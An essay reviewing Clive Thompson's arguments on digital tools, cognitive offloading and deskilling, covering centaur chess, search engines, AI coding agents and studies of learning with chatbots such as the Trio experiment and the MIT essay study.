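# Clive Thompson on generative AI, cognitive offloading and learning

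## The 2013 argument that computers improve human thinking

Clive Thompson, born in 1968, is a Canadian journalist who writes about technology and its social effects for The New York Times Magazine and Wired. In his first book, *Smarter Than You Think* (2013), he argued that search engines, blogs, social networks and other digital tools were, on balance, making people think better. Since 2022 he has reported on AI systems that write code and prose, and on the worry that people who rely on them lose skill.

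Both the optimism and the worry concern cognitive offloading, which means using a tool or another person to reduce the mental work a task needs, as when a phone's contact list saves its owner from memorizing numbers. Offloading can lead to augmentation, in which a machine extends what a person can do while the person still does part of the thinking. It can also lead to deskilling, in which a person loses an ability, or never acquires it, because a machine does the work that used to exercise it. In these terms, Thompson claimed in 2013 that the tools of the day mostly augmented people's thinking.

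### Chess with a computer as partner

Thompson opens the book with chess, in a chapter that ChessBase printed in *How technology is changing our minds* (2013). In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that calculated two hundred million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov over six games. Thompson writes that grandmasters had expected this for years because people and computers play so differently, and sooner or later the person would make a mistake that the computer wouldn't. A grandmaster spends years building a mental library of games and draws on it intuitively. A computer of that period calculated the options from the current position, dropped the losing lines and ran the calculation again on the promising ones, some five to seven moves deep.

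Kasparov then wondered what would happen if a human and a computer played on the same side. In June 1998 he met Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, in what he called advanced chess. Each man had an ordinary computer, off-the-shelf chess software and a database of hundreds of thousands of past games, and each game lasted at most an hour. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov compared the experience to learning to drive a racing car. He had to sense which ideas to give the program, when to abandon a line and when to ignore the program's advice. Players later called a human-computer team a centaur.

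Thompson's main example is a 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament, open to people and machines in any combination. Many teams included grandmasters rated around 2,500, but the winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, were rated roughly 1,400 to 1,700. They ran five programs on three home computers, checked whether the programs agreed, searched databases for precedents, and sometimes chose a move the programs rated low because they thought it would rattle the opponent. They also beat a version of Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer, which was playing alone. Thompson attributes their win to their expertise at collaborating with computers, which included knowing when to rely on the machine and when to rely on themselves. He concludes that the smartest player at chess is "the two together, working side by side," rather than a human or a computer alone.

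One tournament is weak evidence for this claim. In his review for The New York Times, Walter Isaacson wrote that human-machine teams "consistently" beat grandmasters and supercomputers playing on their own, but Thompson's two events can't show that. Thompson also takes the 3–3 score in the Topalov match to mean that Topalov was better at using the computer. But the computers may have erased the earlier 4–0 gap by doing so much of the work that the difference between the two players no longer mattered much.

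In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Technology Making Us "Smarter Than You Think"* (2013), Thompson called the chess story a metaphor for the whole book, in which he asks what happens when people stop thinking in isolation and start thinking with each other and with computers.

### A search engine as a memory partner

Thompson borrows an idea about memory from the Harvard psychologist Daniel Wegner, who noticed in the 1980s that couples divide up the work of remembering. One spouse knows the in-laws' birthdays, the other knows the bank account numbers, and each knows whom to ask. Wegner called this transactive memory, which means remembering who or what holds a piece of information instead of the information itself. In *Is Google wrecking our memory?*, an excerpt from the book, Thompson (2013) argues that people have begun to rely on search engines and phones to remember things, as they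 have long relied on spouses and workmates.

His main evidence is an experiment by Betsy Sparrow of Columbia University, a former student of Wegner's. Sparrow had people type trivia sentences into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. They read on the screen that the computer would not keep some of the sentences and had saved each of the others in one of five folders with generic names like FACTS or ITEMS. People were less likely to recall a sentence they believed the computer had saved. When Sparrow asked only whether an item had been saved or erased, they did better on the saved items, and in a further experiment they were good at naming the right folder.

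Thompson accepts the result but doesn't share the alarm about it. He points out that human memory was never good at detail. In a 1990 study by the psychologist Walter Kintsch, people could repeat sentences nearly word for word after forty minutes, but four days later they remembered only the meaning. People have always relied on outside sources for details, often other people, and this helps them. People who learned to assemble a radio as a group and were tested with the same group a week later remembered more steps than people who worked alone. Thompson thinks a machine even has an advantage over a colleague. When he wanted the name of the Pakistani region where American drones were striking, a colleague would have just told him "Waziristan," but his search led him to an article on the strikes, and he spent fifteen minutes learning about the subject.

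Sparrow's experiment supports less than people have claimed for it. Her subjects typed in trivia they had no particular reason to care about, and the change was in which part of it they remembered. This is not evidence that memory is declining in general, or that the habit is harmless when a person needs to understand the material. Wegner himself drew a more anxious conclusion from the same experiment. In *The Internet Has Become the External Hard Drive for Our Memories*, an article for Scientific American, he suggested that the internet may weaken the impulse to commit even important, newly learned facts to memory. The group studies that Thompson cites involved people who each knew something and could prompt one another, and he extends the finding to machines by analogy.

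### Writing for readers

Thompson (2013) makes the second argument in *Public Thinking*, the book's second chapter. Before the internet, he observes, the average adult wrote almost nothing after leaving school except for work. By his own admittedly crude estimate, people were composing 3.6 trillion words a day by 2013 in e-mail and social media alone. He grants that most of this writing is bad, but he is interested in its effect on the writer. Half-formed thoughts look different on a page, where the writer can inspect them. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, told Thompson that he sat down with five or six ideas for a blog post about a film, found he wasn't sure what he was trying to say, and had to work it out as he wrote.

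Thompson names two mechanisms. The first, which psychologists call the generation effect, is that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. In a 1978 experiment he cites, people remembered words they had written better than words they had only read, and the researchers attributed the difference to effort. The second, the audience effect, is the change in people's performance when they know that others are watching. It can hurt performance, as when athletes and musicians choke, but Thompson holds that for analytic thinking, the effort of making oneself clear to somebody else mostly helps.

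One of his favourite studies came from Vanderbilt University in 2008. The researchers showed several dozen four- and five-year-olds patterns of coloured bugs and asked them to predict the next bug in each sequence. One group solved the puzzles in silence, another explained their reasoning into a tape recorder, and a third explained it to their mothers, who listened without helping. All the children then tried harder patterns. The silent group did worst, the tape recorder group did better, and the children who had talked to their mothers did best, solving about twice as many as the silent group.

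The children were talking to their mothers, which is quite different from writing a blog. Thompson's examples of older students are more relevant. He says they write longer and better-organised essays for readers in another country than for their own teacher. Brenna Clarke Gray, who taught English at Douglas College in British Columbia, told him that students who normally handed in short essays without citations stayed up until two in the morning sourcing their Wikipedia entries, because Wikipedia's editors deleted anything with bad sources. These cases are suggestive, and in all of them the students did their own writing. The blogs and wikis Thompson praised brought people's writing to readers but, unlike a chatbot, did not produce it for them.

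### What the user still has to do

Thompson was also hopeful about software in schools. Jacob Silverman's *Clive Thompson's 'Smarter Than You Think' a digital love letter* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) lists learning calculus in elementary school among the feats Thompson credits to people working with their devices. Silverman was not persuaded, and asked whether the computer games in underfunded schools were covering up political and social problems.

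In interviews, though, Thompson talked at least as much about what schools were failing to teach. On a podcast for librarians, Circulating Ideas' *Clive Thompson*, he described a study in which a professor in Charleston had students answer questions using Google. Most took the first link. The professor then secretly reversed the order of the top ten results, and the students still took the first link. They were comfortable using Google but had almost no idea how it ranked pages. Thompson thought a teacher could explain the ranking in fifteen minutes, but that hardly anyone had bothered.

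At the very start of the book, Thompson writes that digital tools can make amateurs far smarter, "assuming (and this is a big assumption) we understand how they work," in a passage that The Marginalian's *Tip-of-the-Tongue Syndrome* (2013) reprints. A memory partner is useful to someone who knows where the partner is strong, weak or biased. People can judge that in a spouse, but they can't easily judge it in a search engine whose owner keeps the ranking method secret. Thompson regards this, rather than forgetfulness, as the big danger of relying on machines to remember.

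Thompson also expects users to know a lot and work hard. He says high school students still have to memorise "tons of knowledge," partly because a society needs shared facts and partly because people form new ideas by thinking over what they already know. "You can't be googling the info; it's got to be inside you," he writes. In *Public Thinking*, he warns that digital tools "give up the rewards only if you work hard and master them." In a line that readers collected in Goodreads' *Smarter Than You Think Quotes*, he says it is a great challenge to know when not to use the tools and when to go back to paper and books.

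These qualifications make the thesis much more modest than the book's subtitle, *How Technology Is Changing Our Minds for the Better*. It applies to people who already know something, understand their tool and are willing to work. How many users fit that description is an empirical question, and the example of the Charleston students is not encouraging.

### Nicholas Carr's objection

The best-known opponent of this view was Nicholas Carr, an American technology writer. In *Is Google Making Us Stupid?* (2008), Carr quoted Thompson's earlier remark that the perfect recall of silicon memory can be a boon to thinking, and replied that the boon has a drawback. He developed this argument in *The Shallows* (2010), and Jim Holt set it out in *Smarter, Happier, More Productive* (2011) in the London Review of Books. On this account, whatever a person learns has to pass through working memory, which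 holds perhaps four items at once, before it reaches long-term memory. Working memory can handle the steady pace of a book, but the web delivers information so fast and from so many sources that most of it is lost.

Carr also argued against the idea that a stored fact is as good as a remembered one. *What Nick Carr (maybe) Misses About Memory and Integration* (Caulfield, 2011) quotes his response to Sparrow's study. Carr wrote that when people consolidate a memory, they connect it to other memories, and that deep conceptual knowledge depends on those connections. A fact stored on a server lacks them. If he is right, transactive memory works well for bank account numbers but badly for anything a person has to reason with.

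Thompson concedes part of this. He told WNYC Studios that he did not believe digital media were making people shallow, because people had been shallow for centuries, but that he "wholeheartedly" endorsed the charge that digital media were distracting. He also agrees with Carr that insight needs knowledge in the head. This contrasts with his earlier remark, quoted by Holt, that "I've almost given up making an effort to remember anything." He disagrees with Carr about whether people offload the knowledge that matters. He thinks they offload dull details, such as phone numbers, and remember what they care about. In a 1979 experiment that he cites, researchers gave baseball fans and non-fans a description of an invented half inning, and the fans later recalled significantly more of it.

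This reply is weak because nobody in the baseball experiment had a search engine, so the experiment can't show what people do when they have one. It does show that people who know a subject absorb more of it, which is a concern for beginners. A pupil who looks everything up from the start may never build the knowledge that makes later facts easier to remember. Thompson knows that interest is the difficulty. He told Circulating Ideas that students search far more persistently when choosing a phone plan than when researching the War of 1812.

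Carr's evidence was thin too. Holt found the experimental support for *The Shallows* "slim and equivocal", because some studies had found that clickable links impede retention, others had not, and none had shown that using the internet harms the ability to learn from a book. Carr soon turned to automation, arguing in *All can be lost* (2013), an Atlantic article published two months after Thompson's book, that overreliance on computers in fields such as aviation and medicine erodes people's performance and judgement. According to an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he also used the generation effect to argue against the optimists: if people learn by producing things themselves, they lose that learning when a machine produces things for them.

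### When the engines outgrew their partners

The chess analogy has aged worse than the rest of the book. Kasparov had already written in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books, 2010) that the computer's superiority had always been a matter of time, and that a fifty-dollar program for a home PC would crush most grandmasters. The centaurs of 2005 won because the programs of the time had weaknesses that a person could cover. The programs then improved much faster than people did. In 2017 AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional engines, without losing any of a hundred games.

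*How To Become A Centaur*, an essay on human-AI teams, raises the question of whether a human partner weakens a machine that is better at chess. In 2005 a human partner did not. With today's engines, in a game played at normal speed, a human partner generally does, because a person who overrules the engine is far more likely to spoil a move than to improve it. Human partners have remained useful longest in correspondence chess, where players take days over a move and the rules allow engines. Even there, top-level games now nearly always end in draws, which leaves a skilled partner little chance to make a difference.

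So "the two together" was right only for a period in the history of chess programs. Chess is a narrow case, with fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and people may keep contributing for much longer in work that lacks both. But the human half of a centaur helps only by supplying something the machine lacks, and chess shows that people can lose that advantage within a couple of decades. The tournaments were also limited evidence from the start, because they measured only how well the team played. Nobody checked whether Cramton and Stephen became better or worse at playing without their computers, so the result has no bearing on deskilling.

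Thompson's argument about writing does not depend on the person outperforming the machine. The children at Vanderbilt learned more by explaining the answers to the bug puzzles to their mothers, even though the mothers could presumably have solved the puzzles themselves.

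## Programmers who let AI write their code, and the skill they may lose

In 2013 Thompson praised search engines and blogs, whose users did their own writing. In 2022 he reported for Wired on GitHub Copilot, a tool that the code-hosting company GitHub had released in June 2021. Copilot took over part of the writing by suggesting code as a programmer typed.

*Grounded Copilot* (2022), an early study of how programmers used Copilot, describes a typical case. A programmer starts to write a function and pauses for a second, and a grey suggestion appears at the cursor that may finish the line or add several more. He already has a good idea of what the code should look like, so he scans the suggestion for familiar names and the expected structure, then accepts or ignores it. Accepting it saves him some typing and the effort of recalling the names of library functions.

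In the terms of Thompson's book, Copilot was acting here as a memory partner for dull details. A function name is much like a phone number, and a programmer who lets Copilot supply it still decides what the program should do. But the researchers also saw programmers use the suggestions to find an approach when they didn't know how to proceed, which meant offloading some of the problem-solving as well.

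*GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer* (2022), which compared Copilot's code with human-written code, concluded that the tool could be an asset to experts but a liability to anyone unfamiliar with the problem or with correct coding methods, because they might trust bad code. The paper also proposed, without testing the idea, that Copilot's suggestions might help novices improve.

### From suggestions to agents

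Thompson's main account of what came next is "Coding After Coders," which The New York Times Magazine published in March 2026. He discussed the subject again on the newspaper's podcast, The Daily, on 14 April. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger whom Thompson quotes, notes that Thompson spoke to more than 70 developers for the article, including some at Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple.

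Many of these developers had largely stopped typing code. They used coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code from instructions in ordinary language. The developer describes a feature to add or a fault to fix. The agent plans the change, writes the code and tests it, and if a test fails, it revises the code and tries again. The developer reviews the result and accepts it or sends it back with further instructions. Some people supervise several agents at once. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's agent Claude Code, runs five at once, according to the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*. One might be running tests while another restructures old code and a third writes documentation.

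The change was quick. Scientific American dates the term "vibe coding" to February 2025, when AI coding was catching on among people who weren't programmers. It dates OpenAI's relaunch of Codex as an agent that handles many tasks in parallel to May 2025.

Agents suit programming because a computer can check much of the work. Willison told Thompson that programmers "have it easy" compared with lawyers. A developer can make the agent run its code to see whether it works, but a lawyer can't check a brief for invented cases that way. But tests catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for, and code that passes can still be slow, insecure or hard to change.

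The developers Thompson interviewed were mostly optimistic. The technologist Anil Dash told him that in creative fields AI takes the soulful part of the work and leaves the drudgery, while for programmers it does the reverse. But the interviewees were not a representative sample. An Apple engineer who regretted the loss of hand-written code spoke only anonymously, to avoid trouble for criticising his employer's embrace of AI. Willison points out that an unknown number of others may be keeping quiet for the same reason.

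Some of what people said about agents that spring is already out of date. In *What do coders do after AI?*, an essay he posted alongside Thompson's article, Dash (2026) wrote that half the time the code would be garbage, but so cheap that the machine could throw it away and try again. By December 2026, agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Developers have less to correct, but they also see less of the code before they have to judge it.

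### Is an agent one more layer of abstraction?

Optimists can point to the history of programming. A layer of abstraction is a programming tool that hides lower-level details so the programmer no longer handles them. Thompson explains the idea by comparing assembly language with Python. In assembly language, the programmer spells out the processor's individual steps, such as copying a value into a particular storage slot. Even displaying a short message takes several instructions, compared with one line in Python. The Python programmer doesn't know which slot holds what, and almost never needs to.

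Rachel Gollub, one of the programmers Thompson interviewed, argues that abstraction has always made some skills unnecessary without doing harm. Her example is memory management. In C, a programmer has to reserve memory for data and release it afterwards. Forgetting to release it gradually uses up the machine's memory, and releasing it too early may create a security hole. Languages such as Java and Python manage memory automatically. Many working programmers have never done it by hand, and their software is probably safer because such mistakes have become rare. Gollub's argument implies that programmers could also lose the skill of writing code without harm.

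This is a good argument, and it explains why many programmers are calmer about AI than writers or illustrators are. But an agent differs from the older layers in two important ways. Python's memory manager follows fixed rules, whereas an agent has to interpret an ambiguous request in English and may write different programs on different attempts. In his Atlantic essay *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah calls generative AI a probabilistic system and says that people should treat its output as a hypothesis to test. Programmers could forget about memory because they rarely had to look beneath the layer that hid it. If an agent makes a mistake that is visible only in the code, somebody has to be able to read the code.

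The older layers also left the programmer to work out the program's logic. Someone writing Python still has to break a problem into steps and decide what happens when a step fails. An agent can do much of that too, so a developer who relies on one may stop practising a skill far more general than memory management.

Agents may not always be less reliable than the software that translates Python for the processor. They became much more capable during 2026, and if their mistakes become as rare as that software's, Gollub will be right about code as well as memory. Chess programs similarly improved until human partners no longer helped them.

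### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Pia Torain, another developer Thompson interviewed, says she began to lose her ability to code after four months of heavy prompting. This is worrying because developers who let an agent write their code still need that ability to decide whether to approve its work.

This is one person's report of her own experience, and she might need no more than a week to relearn what she lost in four months without practice. The closest measured case in these sources comes from medicine. Appiah describes a study in which doctors used an AI system for three months to spot polyps during colonoscopies. Their detection rate without it was then six percentage points lower. But he also cites pooled data from 24,000 patients, in which AI assistance raised detection by roughly 20 percent. Patients were better off with a slightly less practiced doctor using AI than with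 the doctor alone. By that reasoning, what Torain lost matters if she has to work without the agent, or if the agent makes mistakes she can no longer catch.

Newcomers face a different problem, because they have no skill to lose. Experienced developers review an agent's work with what programmers might call code sense, a feel for whether code is sound, efficient and well structured. They developed it by writing code, watching it fail and fixing it. A newcomer who has only prompted an agent has had much less of that practice. If nobody learns by writing code, it is hard to see who will be able to judge AI-written code once today's senior developers retire.

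Newcomers may also have trouble finding jobs where they can learn. Thompson cites research by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson on coders aged 22 to 25. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues reported in 2025 that employment of software developers in that age group had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers had held up. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that coding bootcamps have contracted sharply, and that a co-founder of one said AI's effect on entry-level jobs had made the business unviable. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) cites a survey of South Korean software experts, who said that employers now look for creative problem-solving, skill with AI and knowledge of the business more than for technical coding skill.

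It is hard to say how much of the fall in jobs is due to AI. The fall began in late 2022, long before agents could do a junior developer's work, when technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Dash says that for plenty of companies "AI" is just a pretext for layoffs the owners already wanted. Thompson also writes that cheaper code could increase demand for software enough to create more work for developers, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

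Perhaps only some people need to keep the old skill. Appiah cites the US Naval Academy, which brought back basic training in celestial navigation because satellite signals can be jammed. Most sailors will never use it, but it may be enough that a few can. A navy can order people to train, however, while a software company that pays juniors to write code by hand may lose them to a competitor once they are good at it.

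### Thompson's position and Newport's

Thompson says the worry about lost skill is justified. He says he has no answer when asked whether the loss matters, so he sides with neither Gollub nor Torain. He was much less guarded about search engines in 2013, when he was confident that people offloaded only what they could safely forget.

He is less guarded about the workplace, where he warns that deskilling weakens workers against their employers. Employers have to bargain with people whose skills are scarce, but have less reason to if a machine can do the same work. Dash expects companies to give routine programming to lower-paid product staff who delegate it to AI. He also thinks coders are badly placed to resist, because they have almost no history of organising and many see themselves as future founders, which inclines them to side with management.

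Newport takes a harsher view. He starts from *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), in which the Marxist political economist Harry Braverman argued that companies use technology to deskill workers because that makes them easier to control. Newport thinks that managing agents requires much less skill than writing elegant code. He therefore expects fewer and worse-paid programming jobs, less stable software and slower innovation. Only the technology companies would clearly gain, because they would save on one of their biggest expenses. He grants that many developers find AI tools useful, but he objects to the idea that assigning work to agents is the natural next step in programming.

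Newport offers no evidence that managing agents takes so little skill, and one of his readers replied that developers who can run dozens of agents and still deliver reliable software will be in great demand. Two of his predictions are also hard to reconcile. If software gets noticeably worse when skilled programmers stop writing it, companies have a reason to keep paying for skilled programmers. Both predictions could still come true if customers accept worse software because it is cheap, but Newport doesn't argue that they will.

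### An experiment on learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, and randomly assigned half of them to work with an AI assistant. The assistant, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, could see the participant's code and would write a full solution if asked. Everyone had written instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes to write two programs: a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI, which covered Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

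The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the control group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the research. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the control group's score, though later papers often call it a 17 percent drop. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points. Such a gap would be unlikely if AI made no difference (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

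The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors participants ran into as they worked. The median was three errors in the control group and one in the AI group. Some errors came from misusing Trio itself, and participants had to understand the ideas the quiz tested to fix them.

The result counts against the hope that developers will come to understand the code simply by having an AI write it, though Gollub could reply that Trio is just the kind of detail an agent ought to hide. But debugging is the skill a supervisor most needs.

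Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What participants did | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
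| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Weighted by the number of people, the last three patterns average about 69 percent, roughly the control group's score, and the first three about 33 percent. So half of these AI users seem to have lost nothing, including some who let the AI write the code. People who retyped the AI's code scored about the same as people who pasted it.

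The experiment can't establish that asking questions protects learning. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and better or more curious programmers may have chosen to ask about concepts. Anthropic says the analysis draws no causal link between the patterns of use and the scores, and the groups are tiny.

Anthropic also calls the participants "mostly junior," which is misleading. More than half had been coding for seven years or more, and only four had three years' experience or less. The experiment therefore tested working programmers learning a new library, and beginners might do better or worse. Torain complains of losing something she already knew, which a one-hour experiment couldn't detect.

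The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people who hand a task to AI learn less from it, and thinks this was obvious. He objects to the finding on speed because about half of the AI group retyped some or all of the AI's code, and he calculates that the rest were 25 percent faster than the control group. He also finds it odd that the researchers used GPT-4o when much better models existed. He argues that a developer who learns less from each task may still learn more overall by completing more tasks. Someone who learns 75 percent as much per task would break even by completing a third more tasks.

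The experiment gives this argument little support. The people who delegated everything took 19.5 minutes and scored 39 percent, while the control group took about 23 minutes and scored 67 percent. The time saved was far too little to make up for what they didn't learn. A current agent would save much more time, but its user would also see less of Trio. For this reason, Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did. Goedecke himself suspects there is no substitute for working through code by hand.

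### Later studies

A later experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), tested coding agents directly by giving computer science students two website-building tasks. It found that agents made the students more productive but harmed their understanding. This fits Shen and Tamkin's prediction that the problem would persist with agents, though it doesn't show that agents are worse than chat. The researchers used automated tools, which they admit are imperfect, to help score the code and write questions for each student.

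*Unpacking Vibe Coding* (2026) studied how students talk to an AI while programming. Top performers explored and refined their understanding over several exchanges. Students learned more when the AI gave explanations, and less when their prompts contained parts of the assignment. The pattern resembles the one in the Trio experiment and has the same weakness, since good students may simply ask better questions.

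Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of people training for elite performance practise differently from older ones, in a way consistent with AI assistance. This does not prove that AI is the cause, according to the paper, which relies on Shen and Tamkin's experiment for the causal claim.

Some researchers want to change the tools. *Agents That Teach* (2026) points out that before AI, a developer with a problem had to search for answers, read explanations, compare solutions and write a fix, and learned something at each step. It proposes that agents restore some of this learning. Anthropic and OpenAI already offer learning modes in Claude Code and ChatGPT.

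A learning mode helps developers only if they have time to use it. Shen and Tamkin told their participants to finish as fast as they could, and several in the AI group said afterwards that they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention to Trio. Employers create similar time pressure. Goedecke argues that companies pay engineers to deliver working software, so an engineer who avoids AI to learn is worse at the job. He suggests that engineers may have to spend perhaps a fifth of their time studying their own code, much as doctors take courses to keep up with medicine.

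## Chatbots in writing and study

A software company pays for working software, so it may not care much whether its engineers learn anything while producing it. A teacher, by contrast, sets an essay on the causes of the First World War because of what students learn by writing it, not because anyone needs the essay. A student who has a chatbot write it misses that learning.

### What Thompson has said

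Thompson has written much more about AI and programming than about AI and prose. His most direct comment on prose is "On Bullshit, And AI-Generated Prose," a Medium essay from December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release. He used the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who care about the truth because they want to hide it, and bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Thompson thought ChatGPT's fluent, confident prose was bullshit in this sense. This is a complaint on behalf of readers, and it has lost some of its force as chatbots have become more accurate and begun to look up sources. It doesn't address whether the person who typed the prompt learned anything.

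In August 2024 Thompson talked for almost two and a half hours on The Gradient, a podcast about AI. Much of the conversation was about how he writes, including his daily routine, how a journalist should convey uncertainty, and how to find the natural end of a piece. He also argued for memorising poetry, even though anyone with a phone can look it up, which is consistent with his view in 2013 that some knowledge has to be inside a person's head. The segment on automation was about software engineering. The Orthogonal Bet's *Clive Thompson on the Ramifications of "Vibe Coding"* (2025) was also about programming, including his own return to it after years away.

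On The Daily in April 2026, Thompson said developers had told him that instructing AI had made them write better English. He also listed wholesale cheating on essays among the technology's uses. The developers' report is plausible, because an agent that receives a vague request may build the wrong thing, and the developer soon finds out that the request was vague. But the developers were judging their own prose. They were also writing the instructions themselves, which is practice that a student who pastes an essay question into a chatbot doesn't get.

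Thompson has said little else about chatbots in schools. His 2020 Wired column, "What AI College Exam Proctors Are Really Teaching Our Kids", was about software that watches students through their webcams during exams and flags suspicious behaviour. He objected that it accustoms students to surveillance. The column appeared two years before ChatGPT and is about catching cheats rather than what students lose by cheating.

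For his own work, Thompson has built small programs that help with writing and research without generating any text. One removes the words from a passage and leaves the punctuation, so that writers can see their own habits. Another, the Weird Old Book Finder, searches for old public-domain books and shows the user one at a time. These programs are the kind of augmentation he praised in 2013, because the writer still does the writing. It is less clear from his public remarks whether he also uses a chatbot for drafting or research.

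### What remains when a chatbot composes

In his 2013 account of writing, Thompson argued that people remember what they produce themselves (the generation effect) and think harder when they have to make themselves clear to somebody else (the audience effect). He also cited Gabriel Weinberg on how blogging forces a writer to defend his opinions. If these benefits come from composing, a person who has a chatbot compose should lose most of them. This is an inference from Thompson's account, which predates ChatGPT by nine years and was not about machines that could write for people.

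The inference doesn't apply to every use of a chatbot. Someone who writes a draft and then asks a chatbot which paragraph is confusing has still written the draft, and can get feedback at any hour. But someone who gives the chatbot a title and accepts the result has neither produced the material nor explained it to anyone.

The effects are harder to predict when the person has the ideas and the machine fixes the sentences. KQED's *Cognitive Surrender* describes an international student named Rismanchian who began using ChatGPT to polish the English in his papers, though the ideas were still his. After several months, he said, "I realized that I cannot write anymore." Like Pia Torain's account of losing her coding ability, this is one person's self-report. But it suggests that polishing isn't always a dull detail that a writer can safely hand over. Choosing the words may be a large part of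 what someone writing in a second language needs to practise.

### The MIT essay experiment

Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab and colleagues tested something close to this inference in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). They recruited 54 adults from universities in the Boston area and divided them into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, another could use a search engine but no AI, and the third had no outside help. Each participant wrote three essays in separate sessions, with twenty minutes for each. They chose from prompts used in the SAT, the American college admissions test. Participants wore caps that recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG), and the researchers interviewed them after each essay.

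In the interview, the researchers asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not quote one correctly, compared with two people in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays.

The search engine group's result is the most interesting for Thompson's argument. They could consult the whole web, and still quoted their essays as well as the people who had no tools. His 2013 view predicts this, since a search engine supplies facts and leaves the composing to the user. The result also suggests that his confidence about search engines can't simply carry over to chatbots.

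The quotation test has limits. The gap narrowed in later sessions, when participants knew the question was coming, so some of the ChatGPT users' trouble in the first session may have been inattention they could correct. Kintsch's memory study also suggests that a person can understand an argument well without being able to recite a sentence of it. Kosmyna and colleagues did not later test whether participants could reason about the essay's topic.

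The EEG recordings are harder to interpret. The researchers estimated how strongly activity in different parts of the brain was connected, and found that connectivity was strongest in the unaided group, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. Kosmyna called this kind of loss a "cognitive cost" in The New Yorker's *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts* (2025). But people who do less of a task can be expected to show less of the brain activity that goes with it. The recordings can confirm that the ChatGPT users were offloading, but not that it did lasting harm.

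Kosmyna also told The New Yorker that the ChatGPT users' essays were "very, very similar," although the prompts were broad and the writers came in on different days. The similarity suggests that many of them took their opinions as well as their wording from the chatbot, since their own opinions would probably have differed. If so, they missed the benefit Weinberg described, because they had no opinion of their own to defend.

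The claim about lasting effects depends on a fourth session, for which only 18 people returned. Nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without help, and nine who had written unaided now used ChatGPT. All wrote on a topic they had chosen before. Seven of the nine former ChatGPT users could not quote from the new essay, compared with one of the nine who had started unaided. The former ChatGPT users also showed weaker connectivity than the unaided group had reached by its later sessions. Kosmyna and colleagues describe this as a sign of "cognitive debt," meaning that saving effort early causes problems later.

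Differences in practice could explain the EEG result more simply. Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone, education researchers at the University of South Australia, pointed out in The Conversation that the unaided group had practised writing without help three times, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time. A fair comparison would have given the former ChatGPT users three unaided sessions too. In a later comment, Milan Stankovic and colleagues (2026) raised concerns about the small sample, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in the paper's reporting. Even with a perfect design, nine people per group would be too few to establish a lasting effect.

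Some news coverage went much further than the paper. In response, Kosmyna and colleagues used the project's website to ask journalists not to say the study found that AI makes people "stupid" or "dumb," or causes "brain rot." They had not used those words, and none of their measurements would justify them.

### Practice and exams in school mathematics

An experiment in a Turkish high school is more informative about learning because each session ended with an exam. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) report it in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly a thousand students took part in four ninety-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems on it, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help.

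The researchers varied the help students had during practice. One group had only their textbook and notes. A second group also had a chatbot running GPT-4, which worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had a tutoring version of the same model. Its prompt included the correct solution to each problem, the mistakes students commonly made, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer.

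During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those with only their books, and students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. In the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the books-only group, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as that group.

The 17 percent is a relative figure. The exams were hard, and the students with only their books averaged roughly a third of the marks, so the loss was around five points out of a hundred. That is still considerable for students who had access to more help than their classmates. Students who had used the plain chatbot also did not think they had learned less, so they were unlikely to correct the problem on their own.

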